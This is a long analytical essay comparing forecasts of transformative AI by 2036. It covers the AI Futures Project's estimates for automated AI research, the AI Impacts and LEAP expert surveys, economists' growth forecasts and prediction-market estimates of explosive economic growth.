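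Every author concluded that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so each of their medians falls before 2028. They also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which implies a very short lag between the two. For example, if one of them gave the researcher a 70 percent chance and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50 percent chance, the second would have to follow by the end of the year in about five out of seven cases where the first arrived.

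The methods are less independent of one another than the table might suggest. Most depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's data or both, so several dates would shift together if the acceleration turned out to be peculiar to one company's benchmark scores. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They had not settled on an explanation for their August model's error.

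Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why three people from METR should have changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. The difference between his forecast and the AI Futures Project's hardly matters for an estimate for 2036.

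### Surveys, guesses and missing bottlenecks

The inputs to the speed-up method are its weakest part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is higher than the 1.04x to 1.2x found in a METR study and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, but lower than the 4x average in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

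Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists what Anthropic left unexplained about the 4x figure, including the wording of the question and how long people spent answering. It suggests that Anthropic say so if it doesn't consider the survey very meaningful. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and poor framing, adding that its own previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

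The forecasters accept that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that a constant bias would largely cancel out because the doubling time depends on how the answers change. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. An error in the current level also has a limited effect. If the true excess is half of Kokotajlo's estimate, the simple formula delays the Automated Coder by one doubling, or five months.

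This reply works only if the bias stayed about the same, which there is some reason to doubt. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. Part of the increase could come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. Kokotajlo's five-month figure already allows for some of this. The surveys alone imply about two months, or three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong model, and he chose a longer figure partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

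Counts of actual work don't depend on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, under all the standard economic models he tried. He had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

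A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection. However much AI speeds up human engineers, it might produce nothing without them, so evidence that AI can work without people should count for much more than evidence of a speed-up. The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do would eventually pass 100 percent, so that at some level of capability it can do all of them. The forecasters consider the alternative, in which people always remain better at some important coding tasks, unrealistic. Kwa, who found the model's default ceiling of 105 percent somewhat arbitrary, made the opposite assumption to the model's, and a 20x speed-up is consistent with both.

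Other bottlenecks might appear later. Lifland suspects that a shortage of good training data would delay the milestone a little, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Halstead worries that AI's reasoning and trustworthiness could become the limit if they improve more slowly than its technical skill. He adds that these problems have held back the speed-up so far, so the trend should already reflect them, unless they get worse relative to everything else. He also cites preliminary results on research taste from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with verifiable answers. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though that covers only a small part of a forecast that runs to 2036.

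Both Lifland and Halstead lengthened their August forecasts to allow for bottlenecks and mistakes they hadn't thought of. Lifland had done the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. He chose 2030, which he later felt had been the better estimate. But forecasts have recently moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the median moved again, to November 2027. Shifts of this size make any forecast for a particular year unreliable, but they would have to be several times larger, and all toward later dates, to make the Automated Coder unlikely by 2036.

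## Expert surveys: what changes when the question changes

The forecasts for automated AI research come mainly from a few people who have studied the subject closely. Surveys gather answers from thousands of researchers, most of whom have no forecasting model and may have thought about the question for only a few minutes. But a survey can randomly assign respondents different questions and compare the answers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this with two milestones that sound almost identical.

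### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered one about full automation of labour. The survey assigned these questions at random.

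High-level machine intelligence is the milestone from Karnofsky's table, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour is reached when somebody could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

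| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

If the probability of high-level machine intelligence rises evenly between 2027 and 2047, it is about 28 percent by 2036. The probability of full automation of labour is still just below ten percent by then. Because the groups were assigned randomly, they should have had similar views about AI on average. The same population of researchers therefore gives an estimate well above Karnofsky's floor with one wording and slightly below it with the other.

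The dates are also in the wrong order. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour would then be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given date. The wording about occupations is even slightly easier to satisfy, since it only requires that suitable machines could be built. Taking responsibility for the whole course of a treatment looks like one more of a doctor's tasks, so it doesn't seem to show that a job is more than its tasks.

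Other surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years. In the journal version of the same paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give 50 percent dates of 2061 and 2136 from the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 from the 2022 survey.

### Why the answers might differ

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The random assignment shows that the choice of questions matters, but the two sets differed in several ways at once.

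Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so researchers who expected a war or a ban might have given later dates for occupations. This could explain a small gap, but hardly one this large. To lower the estimate from 28 percent to 10 percent, a disruption would have to prevent the milestone in nearly two thirds of the cases in which it would otherwise arrive by 2036.

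The order of the questions could matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a hard case could have led them to choose a later date, and the people asked about "every task" had no such prompt.

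Respondents might also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". That would be a misreading, because the definition covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey*. The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last also count against this explanation. Computing and mathematics received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to be among the last automated, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated well before plumbing.

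Finally, some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher working quickly through a questionnaire could misread the definition in the same way, and would then have been forecasting how long the economy takes to change. Nobody knows how many respondents did this, so the 2116 figure is hard to use as a forecast of either capability or adoption.

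The survey can also be used to estimate AI's impact. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 percent chance after thirty years. If the chance rises evenly between those two points, combining it with the arrival dates for high-level machine intelligence, using the lag formula, gives about a seven percent chance of dramatically faster progress by 2036. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians with an averaged forecast, but it puts a milestone close to transformative AI below the floor even with the wording that produced the early dates.

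### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both groups received the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group's answers reached 50 percent after 34 years (about 2057) and the second group's after 17 years (about 2040).

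One possible reason is that a sceptic can easily give each year a low probability, but has to choose some year when asked when the chance will reach 50 percent. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

Karnofsky's claim gives a probability for a fixed year, and questions asked in that form produce later dates. If AI Impacts had asked everyone for a probability by 2036, the result would probably have been below 28 percent.

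The combined dates also depend on statistical choices. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and points out that both steps require judgment. Averaging also makes an early date such as 2027 easy to misunderstand. If one researcher in five gave the milestone a 50 percent chance by 2027 and the others gave it none, the average would be 10 percent, although nobody gave that answer.

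Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15 percent took part, which its *FAQ* argues is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and that those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence about eleven years earlier than other respondents. This bias would, if anything, make the combined dates too late.

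### Forecasts from before the recent models

These answers are now more useful as history than as forecasts. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine learning paper within 12 years, to research and write one within 19, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. The title of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that expectations had moved earlier overall, but they had not for the mathematical problems. According to Todd, the median estimate for those was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered, and that by October it had solved hundreds of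 other important open problems.

Researchers have sometimes moved their forecasts later between surveys. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the subsequent surveys and three had earlier ones. AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to distrust the late dates for intellectual work, but it is less relevant to a task such as wiring a new house, which researchers in 2023 expected AI to be able to do 17 years later.

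### One panel, several milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has asked the same people about several milestones. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's answers are more recent than those of AI Impacts, and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, AGI was defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the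 median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. For a forecaster with these numbers, the overall probability reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the probability conditional on the panel agreeing this century reaches 62.5 percent.

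The overall probability by 2039 is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20 percent. If the yearly chance is constant from mid-2026, the probability by the end of 2036 is about 16 percent. If the yearly chance starts near zero and grows steadily, it is about 12 percent. The panel's experts therefore probably put AGI slightly above the ten percent floor, although a forecast with most of its probability in the last few years before 2039 could fall below it.

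The LEAP forecast is surprisingly low compared with the AI Impacts survey. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task, physical or not, more cheaply than people. After two and a half more years of progress, the LEAP experts gave about a 40 percent chance by 2050 to a system that needs no physical skill and may cost five times as much as a person. The surveys asked different people, and the LEAP figure is a median, while the AI Impacts figure comes from an averaged curve. The LEAP system must also be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Even so, the easier milestone did not get the earlier date in these surveys, contrary to the usual assumption.

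In the same wave, panellists also placed AI in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

| Impact of AI by 2040 | Experts, average | Superforecasters, average |
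|---|---|---|
| Level 8, technology of the century | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | 11% | 8.5% |

Level 9 and above most closely matches Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Experts give it a 35 percent chance by 2040, and superforecasters 31.5 percent. Either figure implies at least ten percent by the end of 2036 if about three tenths of the probability falls by then. If the probability builds up evenly, the experts' figure for 2036 is about 25 percent. Counting Level 8 as transformative would double the experts' 2040 figure to 70 percent, so whether AI has to matter more than electricity affects the estimate more than any difference between experts and superforecasters.

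The panel's experts seem to consider an impact as large as agriculture's by 2040 more likely than AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians, because a few very high answers raise an average. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a probability of well over ten percent that AI has this impact without most panellists agreeing that AGI exists. This could happen if AI transformed science without matching professionals in every office job, or if it met the definition some years before the panel agreed that it had.

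### The panel's views on AI research

The fourth wave, in late 2025, covered AI research and development. It included no question about when AI would automate AI research, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports several answers that indicate what panellists expected.

The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of very hard programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, but the 2030 forecast was still about five years too late.

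The experts' forecasts for companies suggest that they did not expect AI to replace most staff soon. The leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee, and the median expert expected that figure to reach $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. If a company could do without nearly all its researchers, its value per employee would probably rise much more, unless it kept them anyway. Experts also expected people with at most a year's experience to make up about seven percent of new hires at large technology companies through 2040, roughly the current share. But they gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more by the end of 2032, which is easier to imagine if AI does most of the work.

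In a small pilot study of research acceleration, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that two years of progress in the near future would match that of the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the medians as 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. It adds that estimates rose to 18 percent, presumably among the superforecasters, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

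The 8 percent now looks low. METR later estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace since 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than before. Progress at one company could therefore be close to three times as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024, but that pace would have to last for two years to meet the condition.

### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in the pilot study, but the LEAP results give little support for a general rule. A consistent gap might have suggested that low forecasts reflect better forecasting judgment. In LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters gave AGI the same 80 percent chance before 2100 as the experts did, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. The median superforecaster also expected AI to succeed by 2028 on 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, while the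 median expert expected this by 2030.

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average expected level on Silver's scale rose from 7.50 to 7.89, among those who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", a level that includes credit cards, as the most likely outcome. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century".

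Individual forecasts vary widely in both groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on the first results, attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters in the fourth wave predicted a score of at least 60 percent on the programming benchmark by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. A group whose median forecast for a milestone is ten percent can therefore include many people who consider it likely and many who almost rule it out.

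### When the panel decides whether AGI exists

The AGI question in the eighth wave is about whether more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need to appoint a judge or test every system on thousands of job tasks, but it makes the forecast partly about opinion. A panellist who expects a qualifying system in 2034, but expects the others to argue about its reliability until 2038, should answer 2038. The date could also be too early, if most of the panel accepted a company's announcement before anyone had checked the 90 percent condition.

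The institute planned LEAP as a three-year survey, but the question runs to 2100. Unless somebody keeps the panel going, panellists are forecasting the opinion of a group that will probably no longer exist.

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to report wrongly. In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the world matched each of several scenarios for AI progress. It then described the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, which are a different quantity. Someone certain that 30 percent of panellists will choose the fast scenario and 70 percent a slower one would answer 30 percent for the fast scenario, while seeing no chance that a majority will choose it. Readers raised the problem in comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, and the blogger titotal published a detailed explanation.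 The institute revised both its report and the post.

The AGI question does not have this defect, because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that a system meets the definition. That agreement may come some time after the system first meets it, so the forecast dates are still somewhat late as estimates of when such a system will exist.

In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and a 20.5 percent chance by 2050. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it is about 7 percent by 2036, below the floor. The figure may be low partly because forecasters thought Bostrom might set a stricter standard than other people or decline to give a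 verdict.

The superforecasters in the 2026 panel gave AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2047, half of their 80 percent. The corresponding figure from the tournament is about 18 percent. The definitions and the people differ, so the comparison cannot measure how much superforecasters changed their minds. But much of the increase probably comes from AI progress in between, since the same panellists raised their forecasts of AI's impact within nine months.

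### How accurate the forecasts have been

The tournament's 7 percent and the 2023 survey's figure for full automation of labour are both below 10 percent, so the accuracy of such forecasters matters for the floor claim. Todd, who is also a LEAP panellist, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. His were more optimistic than most, but AI still progressed faster than he had predicted on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. He had forecast a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

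Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who took what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

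These errors are not independent. Todd attributes many of his own to one mistake. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress returned to the older rate, the same caution could produce accurate forecasts.

Another set of forecasts, for 2025 alone, missed by less than those Todd describes. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research engineering. Their largest miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62 percent and AI reached 82. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent and the result was 72.6. In both of these cases, as in those Todd describes, forecasters underestimated progress.

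For test milestones, this record is a good reason to raise a low forecast, because the errors were about the same kind of event. A forecast close to the floor needs only a small correction to reach it. The 2023 researchers gave full automation of labour a ten percent chance by 2037, so moving their forecast one year earlier would make that ten percent by 2036. The tournament figure would reach the floor if superforecasters had been three or four years too late. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years too late, though he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

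This evidence applies less directly to the automation of AI research. Much of that research is programming and mathematics, where forecasters underestimated AI most, but benchmarks do not test whether a system can choose a promising research question. Still, the forecasters' error makes a very low probability of automating AI research hard to defend. Researchers who expected AI to take decades to solve a Millennium Prize problem also expected it to take 19 years to write a good machine learning paper, probably for similar reasons.

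The case for raising forecasts of economic impact is weaker, because most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Low growth forecasts, such as those the Forecasting Research Institute has collected, therefore should not be raised by the full size of the error that forecasters made about benchmarks. But this success is not much evidence for low growth forecasts, because someone who expects explosive growth to begin in 2034 would also have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026.

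## Explosive growth: economists, forecasters and markets

At 30 percent a year, the world economy would double in about 2.6 years and grow almost fourteenfold in ten. Explosive growth is the hardest of the four kinds of milestone to reach by 2036, because capable AI must exist, firms must adopt it on a huge scale, factories and power plants must keep up, and the growth must appear in the national accounts. If the deadline is May 2036, when Karnofsky's twenty years end, the last full year of accounts will be 2035.

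The physical investment alone would make explosive growth hard to sustain. Rich economies use very roughly three dollars' worth of buildings and equipment for every dollar of yearly output. Expanding that stock by 30 percent in a year would take investment equal to about 90 percent of output, leaving only about 10 percent for everything else. Explosive growth could therefore last only if machines earned back their cost much faster than they do today. A single year of it might be easier if AI got more out of existing equipment, for example by running factories through the night.

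Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, put the probability of explosive growth driven by AI by the end of the century at at least 10 percent. Karnofsky gave the same figure for a deadline 64 years earlier. Forecasts of transformative AI can also be mistaken for forecasts of growth. In his full report, Davidson described Cotra's transformative AI as AI that "drives" world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, and gave her probability as about 50 percent by 2050. But her definition assumed full adoption, so the 50 percent is not a forecast of the growth that statisticians will measure.

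### What economists forecast

The most detailed evidence on growth comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast US economic growth, first with no assumptions about AI and then under three scenarios for AI's capabilities by the end of 2030.

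In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the "rapid" one, AI researchers do years of work in months or days, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and robots can work in any home or factory. Each ability has to be as cheap and reliable as a human professional's work, but it doesn't have to be in use.

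| Group | Average chance of the rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–2049, no scenario assumed | Growth in 2025–2029, rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are medians of yearly averages. For 2025 to 2029, with no scenario assumed, the median was about 2.5 percent in every group. Most government agencies and banks expect slightly less, about 2 percent. For the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues report around 4 percent by 2050 for economists and AI experts together, which is about how fast the US economy grew from 1951 to 1973.

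The average economist forecast ordinary growth despite giving a 61 percent chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. The 14 percent chance of the rapid scenario may now be too low, given how fast AI has improved since the survey. But even if that scenario were certain, the median economist would still expect growth of 3.5 percent.

Karger and colleagues also estimated how likely respondents thought very high growth was, by fitting a curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and averaging the curves. In the rapid scenario, economists gave about a 5 percent chance to growth above 10 percent a year in 2045–2049, and AI experts gave it about 10 percent. With no scenario assumed, the economists' figure was about 1 percent. The curves stop at 10 percent growth, a third of the 30 percent that counts as explosive. When an expert's median forecast was above 30 percent, the researchers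 asked whether it was a typing error.

The economists' forecasts do not imply that explosive growth has at most a 1 percent chance by 2036. They are for five-year averages, and one year of 30 percent growth followed by four at 3 percent averages only 7.9 percent. They also cover the United States, not the world. The biggest problem is that they leave out most of the 2030s and early 2040s. The earlier forecast period finishes before the end of 2030, the date the rapid scenario describes, and the later one begins in 2045. An economist who expected a boom in the 2030s that was over by 2045 could not record it. One economist suggested that growth might be fastest while firms are adopting AI and then fall back once they have finished. But most of the economists' explanations describe gradual change, so it is unlikely that many of them expected such a boom.

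The sample also has weaknesses. About 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which changed the growth forecasts little. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answered a shorter version in February 2026. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main sample, but expected growth of only 4 percent in the late 2040s in that scenario.

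Among all the experts, differences between the scenarios account for only about 5 percent of the variation in growth forecasts for 2045–2049. The rest comes from uncertainty and disagreement about how AI with given abilities would affect the economy. The 5 percent may understate how much AI progress matters, because Karger and colleagues capped extreme forecasts and because some respondents expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario. Still, it suggests that people who agree about when AI will be able to do most work can disagree widely about growth.

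### Why growth might stay ordinary

The economists' most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One respondent recalled that the median manufacturing company took fifty years to switch to electricity. Firms have to redesign their work around a new technology, and regulators may hold them back.

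*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that economists also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Others cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. This second set of pressures helps to explain why growth would be 2.5 percent rather than 3.5, but it is too small to explain why growth would be 3.5 percent rather than 30. Slow adoption and slow construction must account for most of that larger gap.

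Measurement can add a further delay. A firm that adopts AI spends money on retraining staff and reorganising its work, but national accounts don't treat most of this as investment, so at first the firm seems to use more resources without producing more. The gains appear later, when the new way of working starts to raise output.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to adopt the products, and adapting organisations and laws to them are separate steps that each take time. On this view, automating AI research would speed up the supply of new methods, but hospitals and builders would still change at their usual pace.

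AI's effect on annual growth depends heavily on the pace of adoption. Suppose AI takes over 23 percent of all work, and the people it replaces immediately move to the remaining tasks. The same workforce then does 1/(1 − 0.23), or about 1.3, times as much work. If this happens in one year, output grows by 30 percent. If it takes ten years, it adds about 2.7 percentage points a year to ordinary growth, and if it takes thirty, it adds less than one. An economist could therefore believe that AI will eventually do a large share of all work and still forecast growth like that of the 1950s.

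Some work might also remain impossible to automate. If people still had to do a fifth of all work, and nothing else could replace it, output could rise at most fivefold, however fast AI did the rest. A fivefold rise is enough for six years of growth at 30 percent a year. The remaining human work, often cited as an argument against explosive growth, would therefore limit how long such growth could last, and would prevent it only if the remainder were large. The speed of adoption matters more for a forecast about 2036.

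### The case for a faster response

Matthew Barnett, who thinks explosive growth is plausible, has bet on it with the economist Bryan Caplan. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan quotes Barnett's argument that human population growth doesn't limit the production of computing hardware, so "an AI workforce can expand very quickly", much faster than people can raise children.

If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as it does in Kwa's model until 2029, the number of AI workers the available hardware could run would double in less than nine months, even without more efficient software. A human workforce takes decades to double, and may never do so.

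Barnett's argument also answers part of the objection about adoption. A new company that starts with AI workers has no old processes to redesign and no staff to retrain, so it could take customers from established firms without waiting for them to change. If AI also designed better robots, and those robots built chip factories and power plants, construction would speed up too. There is a separate dispute, about self-sufficient AI, over how much of this work AI could do without people.

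Long-run history gives the argument some support. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* models world output since at least 10,000 BCE to test the view that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Growth has sped up enormously over that period. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 percent probability that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2043. But growth in the leading economies has not sped up for more than a century, which is a reason to distrust a simple extrapolation.

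The same post discusses models that can explain both facts. In them, growth accelerates when higher output leads to a larger population, because more people produce more ideas and more output. In modern times, higher output has stopped leading to a larger population, so the models do not predict faster growth since 1880. If output could buy more AI workers, and they could replace people in research and production, higher output would again lead to more ideas and more output. The models describe what would follow from such AI, but they do not predict when it will arrive or how completely it could replace people.

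Published economic estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ largely because they assume different levels of AI capability and adoption. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which assumes the adoption he considered realistic in the near term. They also cite Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, in which AI can do most of what workers do and productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year.

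Yet the economists who answered 3.5 percent were assuming the survey's rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms human researchers and robots can do most physical work. That is already much of what Barnett's argument requires. The economists may have underestimated how different such a world would be, since nobody has seen a technology that could help to install itself. But Barnett also has to be right about timing. If general AI arrived in November 2030, the Metaculus median, about five years would remain to build enough chips, robots and power plants for output to jump by 30 percent before Karnofsky's deadline.

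### What crowds and markets estimate

Forecasting sites have questions that address explosive growth more directly. On Metaculus, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) covers the chance of 30 percent growth in any of the 15 years after human-level AI, and *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* covers the time between AGI and growth of 25 percent. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) is based on the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a series of markets called *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* covers the same event with different deadlines.

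| Question | Estimate | Participants | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | 174 | November 2025 |
| Metaculus: time from AGI to 25% growth | 3.35 years | 69 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus: 30% growth by the start of 2043 | 15% | 43 | March 2024 or later |
| Manifold: 30% growth before 2035 | 25% | About 44 | May 2025 |
| Manifold: 30% growth before 2043 | 45% | About 30 | July 2025 |

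The two estimates for 2043 concern essentially the same event, but one is three times the other. That difference determines whether the probability by 2036 reaches the floor. If Metaculus's 15 percent is spread evenly over 2027 to 2042, a little over 9 percent falls by the end of 2036, just below the floor. The figure would be lower if later years were more likely, as they probably are. The Manifold traders, by contrast, gave a 25 percent chance before 2035.

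The bet's break-even probability falls between these two. Barnett receives $2,000 worth of shares, at their 2023 price, if explosive growth happens by 2043, and pays $500 worth if it doesn't. Counted in shares, he breaks even at a probability of 20 percent. This is only a rough guide to what either man believes, because explosive growth would probably make the shares, and everything else Barnett owned, worth much more.

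The 58 percent comes from the largest group, but it is a conditional probability, and the forecasters disagree widely. In an earlier Metaculus snapshot of 166 forecasters, the median was 59 percent, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 25 to 75 percent. The estimate also allows 15 years after human-level AI arrives. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, growth could reach 30 percent in 2044, long after 2036, and still count.

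The estimate of 3.35 years between AGI and 25 percent growth would make such growth by 2036 quite likely. Metaculus forecasters give general AI a 50 percent chance by November 2030, which leaves almost six years until October 2036. If 25 percent growth follows within 3.35 years half the time, the lag formula gives at least a 25 percent chance of it by then, as long as an early AGI doesn't mean a longer wait. However, the median lag is not much of a guide because the distribution is so wide. In January 2025, when Metaculus had 63 forecasters on this question, the median was about four years and the middle half of the distribution ran from nearly two years *before* AGI to almost 15 years after it.

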